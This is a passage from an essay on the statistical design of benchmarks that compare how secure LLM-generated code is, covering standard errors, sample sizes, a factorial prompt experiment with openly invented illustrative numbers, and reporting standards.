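| Comparison with the family's first version | Change in gap, points | p-value | Standard error, points | Detectable change, points |
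|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, newest | −2.7 | 0.486 | 3.9 | 10.9 |
| MiniMax, newest | −5.6 | 0.023 | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek, middle | −1.1 | 0.587 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen, newest | −5.0 | 0.006 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Moonshot, newest | −3.7 | 0.015 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| MiniMax, middle | +1.0 | 0.401 | 1.2 | 3.3 |

The number of tasks was the same each time, so the difference must come from the models. MiniMax's first two versions are the same size and came out two months apart. They probably succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, so even a small overall change is noticeable. Google's oldest and newest models are two years apart. The newer one is much better on some tasks and much worse on others, so the average depends heavily on which tasks are in the benchmark. Wang (2025) describes the same pattern across many tests in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and therefore recommends comparing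 models task by task.

A benchmark would need about 1,900 tasks to detect a change of 2.7 points between models as different as Google's. In Miller's example, which uses more similar models, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions. If researchers kept only 30 of CWEval's tasks for the final test, they could detect only changes of about 22 points or more in Google's gap.

Even these figures are probably optimistic, because many of CWEval's tasks are translations of each other. When Miller allowed for translations in a test of 250 maths questions in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The effect on CWEval may be smaller, since the same weakness can be common in one programming language and rare in another.

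### Why more programs per task are not enough

Santos de Moura and colleagues say that collecting 100 programs per task instead of 10 makes their results more reliable. This is true, but it helps less than one might expect. Miller splits the uncertainty into two parts. For $T$ tasks and $n$ programs per task from each of two models, A and B,

$$\text{standard error}^2 = \frac{1}{T}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{n}\right)$$

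Here $\omega^2$ measures how much the true difference between the models varies from task to task, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each model's answers to the same task vary. Adding tasks shrinks both parts, whereas generating more programs per task shrinks only the second.

In Google's case, the whole bracket is about 0.18 (the squared standard error, 0.039², times 119). Each program either counts as working but insecure or doesn't, so neither $\sigma^2$ can exceed 0.25. With 100 programs per task, the second part of the bracket is therefore at most 0.5 / 100, or 0.005, less than 3% of the total. Collecting 1,000 programs per task would lower the detectable change from 10.9 points to 10.7 at best, while using four times as many tasks would halve the detectable change.

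The first few repetitions still help. The smallest detectable change could be as large as 21 points with one program per task, but at most about 12 with ten. Wang found that when each model answers each question only once, variation in its answers adds more noise than the choice of questions in most tests.

Repetition is also enough if the claim is only about these 119 tasks. The choice of tasks then doesn't matter, and the standard error is at most 0.65 points. Google's drop of 2.7 points is more than four times that, so the gap on these tasks almost certainly narrowed. Whether it would narrow on other tasks of the same kind is unknown. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the American standards agency NIST, warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results mix up different notions of performance.

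### An experiment for chain-of-thought prompting

Earlier experiments could not separate the effect of reasoning step by step from the effect of security advice, because they left out at least one combination, such as steps alone or remedies alone. A clean test needs all four:

| Prompt | First addition to the task | Second addition to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Advice on code layout | Advice on naming variables |
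| Steps only | "List what the function must do, plan it, write it, then check it." | Advice on naming variables |
| Security only | Advice on code layout | "Treat text from users as untrusted and remove anything harmful before using it." |
| Both | The steps | The security advice |

The advice on layout and names is filler that keeps all four prompts the same length. Without it, a prompt with steps might change the code just by being longer. The security advice is the same for every task and doesn't mention line breaks or any other particular attack. If it did, the experiment would mostly test whether a model can copy the answer from the prompt.

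The researchers should send every prompt to the same dated model version, on the same tasks, in alternating order. They should switch off built-in reasoning at first, because a step-by-step prompt is most likely to help there. OpenAI advises users to ask GPT-5.2 to outline its steps when its reasoning is off. A second round with reasoning on would show whether any benefit remains. Each program should then be run through both the functional and the security test.

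The results might look like this. All the numbers are invented.

| Prompt | Functional score | Joint score | Conditional vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 50% | 38% |
| Steps only | 84% | 52% | 38% |
| Security only | 76% | 62% | 18% |
| Both | 81% | 70% | 14% |

Step-by-step prompting alone helps the model write more working programs and raises the joint score by 2 points, but the vulnerability rate stays at 38%. Security advice alone raises the joint score by 12 points, although fewer programs work.

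Together, the steps and the security advice raise the score by 20 points, compared with the 14 expected from adding their separate effects. The extra 6 points are the interaction, and here they mean that the steps help the model apply the advice. A negative interaction would mean that the two effects partly overlap. A study with only the first and last prompts would report a 20-point gain from "chain-of-thought prompting", even though steps without security advice raised the score by only 2 points.

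The interaction is the hardest part to measure because it is a difference between two differences, and chance affects both. If a prompt's effect varied between tasks as little as the change between MiniMax's first two versions, 119 tasks would be enough to detect a 3.3-point effect from steps or advice alone, but the interaction would have to be about 4.7 points. The invented interaction is large enough to detect, but the 2 points from steps alone are not. Real effects can be this small. When Peng and colleagues added a one-sentence security reminder to CWEval's prompts, four models' joint scores changed by between −2.7 and +3.9 points. An experiment on steps would probably need several hundred tasks, and more if many of them are translations.

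### What researchers should report

Baltes and colleagues require every study to state the exact model version, the settings that the researchers chose, the date of the runs and all prompts. To check a comparison of code security, other researchers need somewhat more:

- the dated model version, the company that hosted it, the dates of the runs and any fingerprints
- the reasoning effort, temperature and token limit, including values left at their defaults, and how many answers hit the limit
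- the compression of each open-weight model
- every prompt in full and, for agents, the harness and its version
- how the researchers chose the tasks, which ones they excluded and which ones are translations of each other
- for each task, how many programs the model wrote, how many worked, and how many both worked and passed the security test
- the standard error of each difference and the smallest change that the study could have detected
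- the cost per answer, in tokens and money
- the programs and test logs themselves, which Cannavale and colleagues put online and Santos de Moura and colleagues offer on request
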